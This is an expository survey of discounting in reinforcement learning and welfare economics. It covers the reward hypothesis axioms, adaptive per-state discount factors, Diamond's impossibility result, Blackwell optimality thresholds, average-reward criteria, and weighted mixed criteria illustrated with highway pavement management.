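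Horizon continuity limits such factors. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) considers an agent with a safe action, which has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.5, and a risky one, which has a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. Always playing safe is worth 20, while taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth only −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. But some programs choose partly at random and count the freedom to choose as a bonus. If their choices are random enough, the factor of 2 leaves the value equation with no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this case because the far future never loses its influence on the value of always taking the risk.

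### A constant factor that fits the best policy

Pitis also partly rescues the constant factor. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy its true utility in every state, and also gives the right value to any single action that the agent follows with the best policy:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × (expected U* of the next state)

U* is the utility when the agent acts as well as possible from then on. These rewards produce the γ = 0.9 columns in the table. They are correct for going down at once and for waiting one period, but not for longer waits.

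An observer who sees only optimal behavior therefore can't tell how patient the agent is or whether its true discount factor varies. With suitable rewards, even γ = 0 is consistent with the behavior. But to write down these rewards, a designer must already know U*, which means having solved the problem.

The rewards also depend on the environment. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. An agent on the high path should now stay there, because staying is worth 50 and moving permanently to the middle path is worth −2. With the old rewards and γ = 0.9, however, staying is worth −30 and moving is worth −20, so the agent jumps down to the middle path and can't get back.

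### Learning from imperfect behavior

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program infers what people want from their comparisons of behaviors, without anyone having to write a reward function by hand. Much of this behavior is far from optimal, especially early in training, so a constant discount factor that values only the best policy correctly can misvalue it.

Suppose a program assumes γ = 0.9 and correctly learns that staying on the high path forever is worth 50 and staying on the middle path is worth 0. It infers that the high path gives a reward of 5 per period. If it values going straight down at 70, it calculates that waiting one period first is worth 5 + 0.9 × 70 = 68. It therefore estimates that waiting loses 2, when the real loss is 10. As a result, it would wait one period to get a one-time prize worth 5, although the people whose preferences it learned would not.

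Pitis shows that the errors in a policy's values depend linearly on how far the policy falls short of the best one in the constant-factor model. A nearly optimal policy therefore gets nearly the right value, but the model can still rank poor policies in the wrong order.

Even with the right factors, it is not clear what people should compare. A video of a robot walking along a cliff edge without falling shows a good outcome but perhaps a bad decision, so one person may judge the outcome and another the risk. Prospects avoid this ambiguity because they include everything that could have happened, but Pitis concedes there is no obvious way to ask people to compare prospects.

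### What the reward hypothesis requires

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask which preferences a reward can express. They consider preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries between such histories. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some date on, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

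If the preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the increase in utility that each new event brings can always serve as the reward. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent might have to remember its whole past. For the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must also satisfy an axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

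Take two possible futures, A and B, and an event t that could come before either. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between A and B by γ(t). This number lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues express the condition through lotteries, so that it refers only to preferences. If γ(t) is 1/2, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

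- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A

If γ(t) is 1, the chances are equal, and the agent does not care whether t delays the better future or the worse one.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy expected utility and this axiom if and only if they can be represented by a reward and a discount factor that both depend only on the latest event. They also compare the axiom with two earlier conditions from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. The table shows what each condition implies when added to expected utility.

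| Added condition | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| Putting the same event before two futures never changes which is better (memorylessness) | Can vary and can exceed 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Can vary between 0 and 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with the same γ below 1 for every event | Constant |
| How much better one future is than another does not depend on what came before (additivity) | Always 1, so no discounting |

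A constant discount factor below 1 is thus a special case that the designer has to impose, since neither expected utility nor consistent planning requires it.

Some goals violate the new axiom because they depend on the past. Suppose an agent moves between two states with the same two actions in each, and the goal is to choose a different action in each state. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. Or suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. In both cases, the agent needs to remember what happened earlier.

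Other goals conflict with expected utility itself. Suppose a taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. A fast but dangerous plan is unacceptable alone, but can be acceptable in a lottery with a very safe plan. The ranking of two plans can therefore reverse when the designer mixes each with the same third plan, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such a goal doesn't always fit their definition of goals and purposes, so they have settled the hypothesis only for people who accept the axioms. Abel and Ho add that judging policies by what is eventually preferred is also one choice among several.

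### Learning a factor for each state

Engineers who set γ below 1 only to reduce noise in a program's estimates have another reason to vary it, because the future is easier to estimate from some states than from others. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small neural network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

Training this network is difficult. A learning program usually adjusts its estimate of a state's value toward a target, which is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the network is trained to reduce the gap between the estimate and the target, it can do so by lowering γ, without learning anything useful about the state. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the network gave nearly every state the same γ, about 0.91.

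AdaGamma instead trains the network to make the target match a second estimate, computed from the next five rewards, the estimated value of the state after them, and a separate reference discount factor. For example, if the reward is 1, the next state's estimated value is 100, and the second estimate is 96, the two match when γ is 0.95.

Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to two standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They tested it on two simulated walking tasks, one with a humanoid and one with a four-legged "ant", and on a navigation task that also records safety costs. They compared it with a constant γ of 0.99, a rule that lowers γ where two value estimates disagree, and a γ network trained on held-out data. The γ network did worse than AdaGamma on every task. The table shows average rewards over five runs for AdaGamma, the constant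 0.99, the disagreement rule, and the best constant they tried in further tests.

| Task and algorithm | γ = 0.99 | Disagreement rule | Best constant γ | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,371 | 6,606 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,101 | 3,621 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 |
| Navigation, SAC | 27.8 | 27.5 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 412 | 434 | 456 (γ = 0.995) | 477 |
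| Ant, PPO | 990 | 1,019 | 1,065 (γ = 0.998) | 1,172 |
| Navigation, PPO | 22.6 | 22.6 | 25.7 (γ = 0.999) | 26.3 |

AdaGamma has the highest average in every row, but much of its advantage over 0.99 comes from 0.99 being a poor choice. In the walking tasks with SAC, the best constant discount factor achieves about two thirds of that improvement. For the ant, AdaGamma's lead of about 350 over that constant is small compared with the standard deviation of 1,155 between its runs. The evidence is stronger for the humanoid with SAC, where the runs differed little. On the navigation task with SAC, the main benefit was a drop in average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, though costs varied widely between runs. On Acrobot, a simple swinging task, AdaGamma made PPO worse.

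To check whether varying γ matters, Wang and colleagues also ran SAC with γ fixed at the average that AdaGamma had learned. SAC then scored 5,830 for the humanoid and 3,462 for the ant, well below AdaGamma. But other constants did better than these averages, so comparing AdaGamma with the best constant in the table is a harder test.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma on the logistics platform of the Chinese retailer JD.com, where a program decides which coupons to offer. The test ran for four weeks with about a million users, half with AdaGamma and half with standard SAC. They report significantly more orders per user with AdaGamma, although the two groups received almost the same overall discount on their purchases. Because they compared it only with standard SAC, a better constant discount factor might explain part of this gain too.

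These results concern how well a program learns rather than which goal it should have. Scores in the simulated tasks are undiscounted sums of rewards, so a γ that varies by state can help an agent pursue a goal that weights every period equally.

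## A planner who refuses to discount

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He objected to valuing later enjoyments less than earlier ones just because they come later. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) places him in the tradition of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Over long periods, small differences in the discount rate have large effects. In an example Lauwers cites, a dollar invested for people 200 years from now has to return about $16 to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about $206 at 2.7%.

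Refusing to discount means setting γ to 1, and over an endless future the total is then usually infinite. Suppose a job pays 1 per period forever, while retraining pays 0 for k periods and 2 per period afterwards. Both totals are infinite for every k, so the agent can't use them to choose between the two. The streams 2, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … also both have infinite totals, although the first is better in one period and worse in none. Other streams have running totals that never settle, such as 1, −1, 1, −1, …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

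Lauwers reports that Ramsey objected to discounting but still used a discount rate in some of his investigations, because many different savings plans can reach the same infinite total.

### What equal treatment rules out

A planner doesn't strictly need a total, only a way to rank streams. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond asked whether a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of streams, could have three properties:

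- Equal treatment: swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference.
- Sensitivity: a stream that is higher than another in at least one period and lower in none is better.
- Continuity: a tiny change to a stream, even one that affects every period at once, can't drastically change its place in the ranking.

Diamond proved that no complete ranking of streams can be continuous, treat periods equally and be sensitive to each of them, and credited the result to Menahem Yaari. Lauwers considers continuity a technical condition, whose meaning depends on how one measures the distance between two streams, so it may look like the easiest to give up. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that, even without continuity, a planner who meets the other two conditions cannot give every stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams.

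The reason is that assigning a number to every stream would require more non-overlapping gaps than the real line can hold. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order, one for each period. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has 1 in the periods whose fraction is below r and 0 in the rest. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to a 1. Sensitivity makes x⁺(r) better than x(r), so x⁺(r) must get a higher number, leaving a gap between the two.

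Now take a larger real number s. The stream x(s) pays 1 whenever x(r) does, and in infinitely many other periods too. By equal treatment, the planner can move the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those other periods without changing the stream's value. By sensitivity, x(s) is better than the rearranged stream, so the gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so the planner can't assign a value to every stream.

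This also proves Diamond's result, because a planner can always express a complete, continuous and sensitive ranking in numbers.

A complete ranking with equal treatment and sensitivity exists if it need not be continuous or numerical. Svensson proved this in 1980, but his proof uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that such a ranking has no explicit description, even if all rewards are 0 or 1 and the planner has to notice only improvements in infinitely many periods. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof contributes almost nothing to the question of how to order streams.

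| What the planner wants besides equal treatment | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Complete ranking, sensitivity and continuity | No (Diamond) |
| A number for every stream, and sensitivity | No (Basu and Mitra) |
| Complete ranking and sensitivity | Yes, but no one can describe it (Svensson, Lauwers, Zame) |
| Sensitivity, with some pairs unranked | Yes, for example overtaking |
| Complete ranking without sensitivity to single periods | Yes, for example average reward |

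Koopmans knew of this conflict. He said he had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but he gave it up to keep his other postulates.

### Overtaking, average reward and Blackwell optimality

One stream overtakes another if its running total is higher from some date on. Retraining's total is lower than the job's at first, equal after 2k periods and higher from then on, so the planner can conclude without a discount factor that retraining overtakes the job for every k.

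But overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) gives an example in which an agent can start the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … at once, or take a reward of c first and start the same stream one period later. Starting at once gives a lead in total reward that alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither stream overtakes the other.

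Average reward is the running total divided by the number of periods, in the limit as that number grows. If the average never settles, the planner can use the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The average is 1 for the job and 2 for retraining, so retraining is again the better choice. But the rewards in any finite stretch of time have no effect on the average. Retraining for 10 periods and retraining for 1,000 both average 2, although the shorter course brings in 1,980 more. Both streams in Jonsson's example average 1, even if c is a million.

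In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell instead compared policies by their discounted totals as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell also studied a slightly weaker criterion, 1-optimality, which allows a policy to fall short of another if the shortfall shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In Jonsson's example, the discounted total for starting at once minus the total for taking c first is 2/(1+γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c. So the agent should start at once if c is below 1 and take c first if it is above 1.

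The two criteria differ when c is exactly 1. The lead is then positive for every γ below 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so both choices are 1-optimal but only starting at once is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality also breaks ties in favor of the earlier reward, preferring a single reward of 1 now to the same reward next period, so it doesn't quite treat periods equally.

| Criterion | Job or retraining | Retraining for 10 or 1,000 periods | Start at once or take c first |
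|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Retraining | 10 | Unranked if c is between 0 and 2 |
| Average reward | Retraining | Tie | Tie for every c |
| 1-optimality | Retraining | 10 | Start at once if c is below 1, tie at 1 |
| Blackwell optimality | Retraining | 10 | Start at once if c is at most 1 |

A formula of Blackwell's, which Dewanto and Gallagher discuss, shows how these criteria are related:

discounted value = average reward / (1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

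The bias measures how much more or less a policy earns in total than it would by earning its average from the start. For retraining, the average is 2 and the bias is −2k, because the agent misses 2 units in each of k periods. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so even a small difference in average eventually outweighs any difference in bias. If the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias is better. Average reward uses only the first term, and 1-optimality uses the first two. Blackwell optimality also uses the remainder to break any ties left.

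### Axioms for a discount rate of zero

Jonsson asks which criteria a planner can use if the discount rate is zero. He allows the planner to leave some streams unranked and starts from five axioms. Two of them are sensitivity and equal treatment. The other three are:

- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop at the same late enough date, it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking. This is Koopmans's stationarity.
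- Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

Overtaking and 1-optimality both satisfy all five axioms. Jonsson proves that, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, if a stationary policy is the best stationary policy under any ranking that satisfies the axioms, it is also 1-optimal among stationary policies. If the ranking can also compare all streams that stationary policies produce, and is continuous in a suitable sense, it must rank those streams as 1-optimality does.

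He also derives this ranking from only sensitivity, the axiom about adding a stream, and a compensation principle. Under this principle, a single reward equal to the stream's average exactly compensates for a one-period delay. Since 2, 0, 2, 0, … averages 1, an agent should accept a reward of 1 as compensation for starting it one period late.

To see why this is enough, suppose two streams have the same average. After each period, the first stream's lead is its total so far minus the second's. These leads form a stream of their own, and subtracting a copy of it that starts one period later, after a 0, gives the difference between the original streams. The planner can therefore compare the stream of leads with its delayed copy instead. By the compensation principle, these two would be equally good if the copy began with the average lead instead of 0. So the first stream is better if its average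 lead is positive. In the example, the leads alternate between 2 − c and −c, so their average is 1 − c, as before.

Jonsson avoids the impossibility results by ranking only streams that stationary policies can produce, which settle into a repeating pattern. Even for these streams, the planner has to compare averages first, and biases only if the averages are equal. No fixed weights can combine the two into one sum, because even the smallest difference in average outweighs any difference in bias.

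For the same reason, the planner will accept any finite loss for a permanent improvement. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to this in 1999. If an investment by the first generation yields benefits forever, the undiscounted gain exceeds any loss to that generation, so the best plan would come close to sacrificing them. Arrow thought it wrong to demand such high saving from any generation. Koopmans had similarly defended discounting in his Nobel lecture. He argued that discounting may deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, but only because providing it would require a large sacrifice from people now. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers replies that Arrow assumes later generations are at least as well off as earlier ones. If growth gives way to decline, discounting can do serious harm. Others have proposed mixtures of discounted and average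 reward, such as Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the choice.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

A planner might try to avoid these difficulties by choosing a discount factor γ very close to 1. The job is worth 1/(1−γ) and retraining is worth 2γ^k/(1−γ), so retraining is worth more only if γ^k > 1/2, or equivalently γ > 2^(−1/k).

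| Periods of retraining (k) | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 1,443 |

No single γ below 1 works for every k. With γ = 0.999, the agent turns down any retraining that takes 693 periods or more. If there are finitely many problems, the agent can use a γ above the largest of their thresholds, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A γ of 0.9994 works for all three rows of the table, but not for k = 10,000.

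Lauwers describes a forest that a discounting planner will destroy however close γ is to 1. Every generation can get 0.25 forever by cutting sustainably. Or n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, after which the next n cut at full capacity and get 1 each. The forest is then gone, and everyone after them gets 0. At γ = 0.9, this second plan with n = 8 is worth 3.02, while sustainable cutting is worth 2.5. For n = 8, sustainable cutting is better once γ is above about 0.953. But at γ = 0.99, the plan with n = 80 is worth 30.25, against 25 for sustainable cutting. Raising γ only makes the planner destroy the forest later.

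In any single Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call the lowest such threshold the Blackwell discount factor. For retraining with a given k, it is 2^(−1/k).

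The proof that it exists relies on such a process having only finitely many stationary policies that don't choose at random. The discounted value of each policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many. Above the highest γ at which any two different values cross, the ranking of the policies no longer changes. The argument doesn't work for the forest, because the planner can choose any n and so has infinitely many policies.

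An agent that knows only a range of possible probabilities and plans for the worst case may also have no Blackwell optimal policy. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the best action keeps changing as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for some common kinds of range, such as those with finitely many corners, one policy stays optimal for every γ above some threshold.

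Earlier researchers often used a different threshold, the γ from which a given Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. Other policies can tie with it above that point. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now, the stream (0, 6, −8) and the stream (0, 8/3, −16/9). Taking the 1 is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards, but at γ = 0.75 the last stream is also worth 1. An algorithm that solves the problem at 0.75 might return that stream, even though the stream is worth less than 1 at every higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75.

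Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the better of two actions can change any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. So an engineer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and finds that the best policy stays the same can't conclude that 0.99 is high enough.

### Bounds and the cost of computing

To be safe, a planner needs an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards, and the common denominator of the probabilities, which is 100 if they are all whole percentages. The discount factors γ at which two policies have equal value are roots of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together, so the largest such γ below 1 must be at least a certain distance from 1.

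The formula can require γ to be extremely close to 1. A model of retraining for 10 periods needs only 11 states and involves no chance, but the formula guarantees the right answer only if γ is within about 10^(−190) of 1, when in fact any γ above 0.933 is enough.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give a much better bound. They show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. Suppose there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and the probabilities have common denominator M. If γ is the Blackwell discount factor, then

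1/γ − 1 ≥ 1 / (4 × W × M^(n−1) × B)

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things, rounding the half down. For retraining with k = 10, W is 2, M is 1 and B is 924, so any γ above 0.99987 is high enough.

When chance is involved, the threshold can be exponentially close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with a process that works like a coin-tossing game. An agent can do nothing, or pay 1 to start a run of tosses. If it gets 10 heads in a row, it receives 1 per period forever. If it gets a tail, it must pay again to start over. Success takes about 1,000 attempts on average, so trying is worthwhile only if γ is above roughly 0.999. If the agent needs 30 heads in a row, γ has to be within about a billionth of 1. No general bound can therefore avoid the factor M^(n−1). For processes without chance, the known worst cases are less extreme, but there is still a gap between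 them and the best bounds.

A γ this close to 1 requires a lot of computation. With a known process, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). For unknown processes, Allamigeon and colleagues cite learning methods whose computation grows with the cube of that horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the calculation about 10 times as long with a known process and about 1,000 times as long with those learning methods.

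Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can avoid this growth, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ rather than on 1/(1−γ). It can therefore find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time. But the planner has to know every reward and probability, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start.

### Average reward in tasks that never end

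*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that learning agents should maximize average reward in tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's inventory or controlling the temperature of a data center. Large tasks have too many states for a program to store a separate choice for each one, so it must look for the best policy among those it can represent. Discounting may not identify one, because an optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value from every state, and a limited set may contain no such policy.

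For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, A and B, but can't tell them apart, so it has to take the same action in both. Action X gives a reward of 3 in room A and nothing in B, while action Y gives 2 in B and nothing in A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, X is better starting from room A, by 4 to 1.33, but Y is better starting from room B, by 2.67 to 2. By average reward, X is better whichever room the agent starts in, with 1.5 per period to Y's 1.

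An engineer could instead average the discounted values over the rooms, but would have to choose a weight for each room. Naik and colleagues object to putting all the weight on the starting state, because the agent may never return to it. If each state's weight is the share of time the agent spends there under the policy, the result is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. In the example this gives 3 for X and 2 for Y. The formula holds for any γ, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

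The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is stronger than this argument. They show only that maximizing the discounted value from a given starting state is a poor way to describe a task without an end. It is still an optimization problem, and a sensible one for someone who cares most about the early periods.

In practice, common learning algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ still matters. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a later reward of 2. If each round takes five periods and the 2 comes in the last, the agent picks the 2 only if γ is above 0.84. They add that the γ an agent needs depends on how long its actions take to have consequences, which it doesn't know in advance, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

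*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) raises the related problem that learning with a γ near 1 works best when the best action is worth clearly more than the next best. Over long horizons, this difference can become too small for an approximate method to detect. At γ = 0.999, retraining for 10 periods is worth about 1,980 and retraining for 11 is worth about 1,978, so an error of 0.1% could hide the difference.

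Critics of average reward object that it ignores every finite loss. An agent that maximizes it has no reason to prefer the shorter retraining, or to avoid wasting its first million periods. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest that average-reward methods could be extended to compare biases, which would break such ties, but an agent could still accept an enormous loss for a slightly higher average.

Naik and colleagues also assume that a policy's average reward does not depend on where the agent starts. This assumption can fail when actions are irreversible. An agent that never chooses to retrain averages a reward of 1 if it starts in the old job, but 2 if it starts already retrained. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that many recent average-reward algorithms rely on assumptions that exclude such cases and can be hard to check.

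The case for average reward also depends on the task lasting long enough. An agent that works for only 1,500 periods earns 1,500 in the old job, but 1,000 if it spends the first 1,000 periods retraining. Retraining earns more only if the agent works for more than twice as long as the retraining takes. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore needs to know that it has enough time, even though it doesn't need to choose a γ.

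## A controller with fixed weights on short-run and long-run reward

Average reward is unaffected by any finite loss, and discounted reward gives almost no weight to the distant future. A controller who cares about both the short and the long run can add the two with fixed weights. An early attempt to combine them was Golabi, Kulkarni and Way's *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (1982), which describes a program that chose maintenance policies for all 7,400 miles of Arizona's highway network. In *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of objectives that add several totals, Feinberg and Shwartz count it as one of the first two papers on the subject.

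### Roads in Arizona and Alaska

Road maintenance fits a Markov decision process well. The state is the road's condition, such as how rough and cracked it is, and the actions are the possible repairs. *20/30 Hindsight*, a later article on the Arizona system, explains that the model covered the wear from traffic and weather and the improvement that different levels of funding could buy. The program then searched for the cheapest way to keep the whole network at a specified standard.

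The designers of Alaska's later system came from Woodward-Clyde Consultants, which also worked on Arizona's system, according to Sebaaly, Venukanthen and colleagues (2001) in *Development of Pavement Network Optimization System*. Alaska's system links the short run to the long run through two policies, which Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni describe in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*. The long-term policy keeps the network in a steady state, in which the share of roads in each condition and the expected yearly cost stay constant. The short-term policy brings the network from its present condition to that steady state by a deadline. Alaska's managers chose a 10-year deadline because a 6-year one would have cost about 20% more.

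Unlike a weighted sum, Alaska's method puts the long-run target first, and the short-run policy only determines how to reach it. The deadline also prevents the managers from putting off the target forever, which a weighted sum would allow.

Golabi and colleagues report that the Arizona system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads, and forecast savings of $101 million over the next four years. These are the developers' own figures, and the savings may have little to do with how the program balanced short-run against long-run reward. In Alaska, where the estimated saving was about 12%, Johnson and colleagues think most of it came from better timing. The department used to repair a whole stretch of road at once because it had built it all at once, whereas the program selected the individual miles that needed work.

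Such systems are also hard to maintain. Sebaaly and colleagues doubted that many highway staff could thoroughly understand the consultants' methods. The Arizona Department of Transportation (2020) reports that every improvement to its early system required changes to the code. The department bought commercial software in 2006 and commissioned another replacement in 2016.

### A weighted sum with no best plan

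Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, studied the weighted sum itself. With a weight of λ on the short run, the score of a reward stream is

λ × (1−γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + (1−λ) × average reward

The factor 1−γ puts both parts on the same scale, so that a reward of 1 in every period scores 1 on each.

Suppose γ is 0.4, λ is 0.5, and an agent chooses each period between harvesting and investing. Harvesting gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Investing gives 0 in that period and 2 in every period after. The table shows what the agent gets if it harvests a few times before it invests.

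| Harvests before investing | Discounted part | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 2 | 1.400 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 2 | 1.460 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 2 | 1.484 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 2 | 1.494 |
| Never invests | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

Each extra harvest raises the discounted part and leaves the average at 2, so the score rises towards 1.5, but no plan reaches it. If the agent never invests, the average drops to 1 and so does the score. There is no best plan, because whenever the agent plans to invest, waiting one more period would give a higher score.

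The same thing happens for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, even if the short run gets only 1% of the weight. This is because γ is below 0.5, so the discounted part favors harvesting while the average favors investing. With γ above 0.5, both parts favor investing, and the agent should invest at once.

An agent that recomputes its plan each period never invests. Every period it faces the same choice, finds that waiting is better than investing now, and harvests again. It ends up with 1.00, the worst score in the table, even though it consistently ranks later investment dates above earlier ones. This agent has no best plan, unlike the agent that abandoned its best plan when its discount factor dropped. It has to choose a plan that is good enough, such as investing after three harvests, which scores within 0.007 of the limit, and then stick to it.

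### Tossing a coin or keeping a clock

To carry out that plan, the agent has to count its harvests. A stationary policy can't do this because its choices depend only on the current state. A deterministic stationary policy either invests at once, scoring 1.40, or never invests, scoring 1.00.

Krass and colleagues found that stationary policies that choose at random can do better than those that don't. Suppose the agent invests with a probability of 10% each period. It is certain to invest eventually, so its average is still 2, and its expected score is about 1.484. With a probability of 1%, the score is 1.498. The agent can therefore choose at random here instead of keeping track of time. But it must keep the probability fixed, because lowering it always raises the score until the probability reaches zero, where the score falls to 1.00.

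They also found that policies that depend on time can do better than any stationary policy, random or not. For example, suppose an investment pays 0 now and 3 in the next period, then wears off, so the agent faces the original choice again. If the agent always invests, its rewards alternate between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, and it scores 1.18. Choosing at random whether to invest, with fixed probabilities, gives a lower score. But if the agent harvests three times and always invests from then on, it scores 1.245. A stationary policy can't be set to harvest early and invest later, because it chooses with the same probabilities each time it faces the choice.

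In general, a controller can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score with a policy that becomes stationary after some date. Krass and colleagues proved this for finitely many states and actions and gave an algorithm to compute such policies. Their policies sometimes needed random choices before that date. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, Feinberg's earlier results imply that an agent that keeps track of time never needs random choices.

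Feinberg and Shwartz describe similar results for other settings. For a random process in continuous time, Ghosh and Marcus found near-optimal policies that maximize discounted reward up to a fixed time and average reward afterwards. Filar and Vrieze studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the score combines a discounted total with an average. Each player in these games has strategies that come as close as desired to the value of the game, but may not have an optimal one.

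### When the weights matter

In the harvest example, the agent can pursue short-run reward first and long-run reward later, so it never has to choose between them, whatever the weights. If the first harvest uses up the seed, however, the agent must either invest at once, for a score of 0.8λ + 2(1−λ), or harvest forever, for a score of 1. There is now a best plan, which is to invest if λ is below 5/6 and to harvest forever if λ is above it.

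Fixed weights can still make the agent abandon its plan. With λ = 0.9, the agent values harvesting today at 1.00 and investing at 0.92, so it prefers to harvest. If the same choice is one period away, the discounted part of the difference is multiplied by 0.4 but the difference in averages stays the same. The agent then prefers investing by 0.028, so it plans to invest next period but harvests when that period arrives.

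This looks like present bias, although the agent discounts at a constant rate and never changes its weights. Delay shrinks the short-run part of each stream's value but not the long-run part, so delaying both streams changes their ranking, which violates stationarity. The agent can keep its plan if it continues to discount from the original date, but then the weight on the short run relative to the long run, viewed from the current date, falls as time passes.

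The two parts never conflict in a special case studied by Hernández-Lerma and Romera, whose work Feinberg and Shwartz also describe. Here the controller chooses the starting state too, at random, with probabilities that keep the chance of being in each state the same in every period. The expected reward is then the same in every period, so the discounted part equals the average whatever γ is. In the original harvest example, the agent can start in the state where it has already invested. This removes the conflict by leaving out the transition, which required sacrifices from the Alaskan managers.

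### Replacing the average with a patient discount factor

Feinberg and Shwartz suggest representing the long run by a second discounted total with a discount factor close to 1. They consider sums of discounted totals more natural and easier to handle than mixtures with average reward. Such sums may arise, for example, when a firm manages projects of different durations or when some of its costs fall as it gains experience. Each total can have its own reward function.

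Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) that, with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the date, and becomes stationary after some date. They also showed that in some problems no stationary policy, even a randomized one, comes close to the optimum, so the policy must depend on the date.

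In the harvest example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two normalized discounted totals, one with a factor of 0.4 and the other, which replaces the average, with a more patient factor of 0.9. The agent scores 1.30 if it invests at once, 1.32 after one harvest and 1.31 after two, so it should harvest once and then invest. Each harvest before investing raises the impatient total and lowers the patient one, and from the second harvest on, the loss is larger than the gain.

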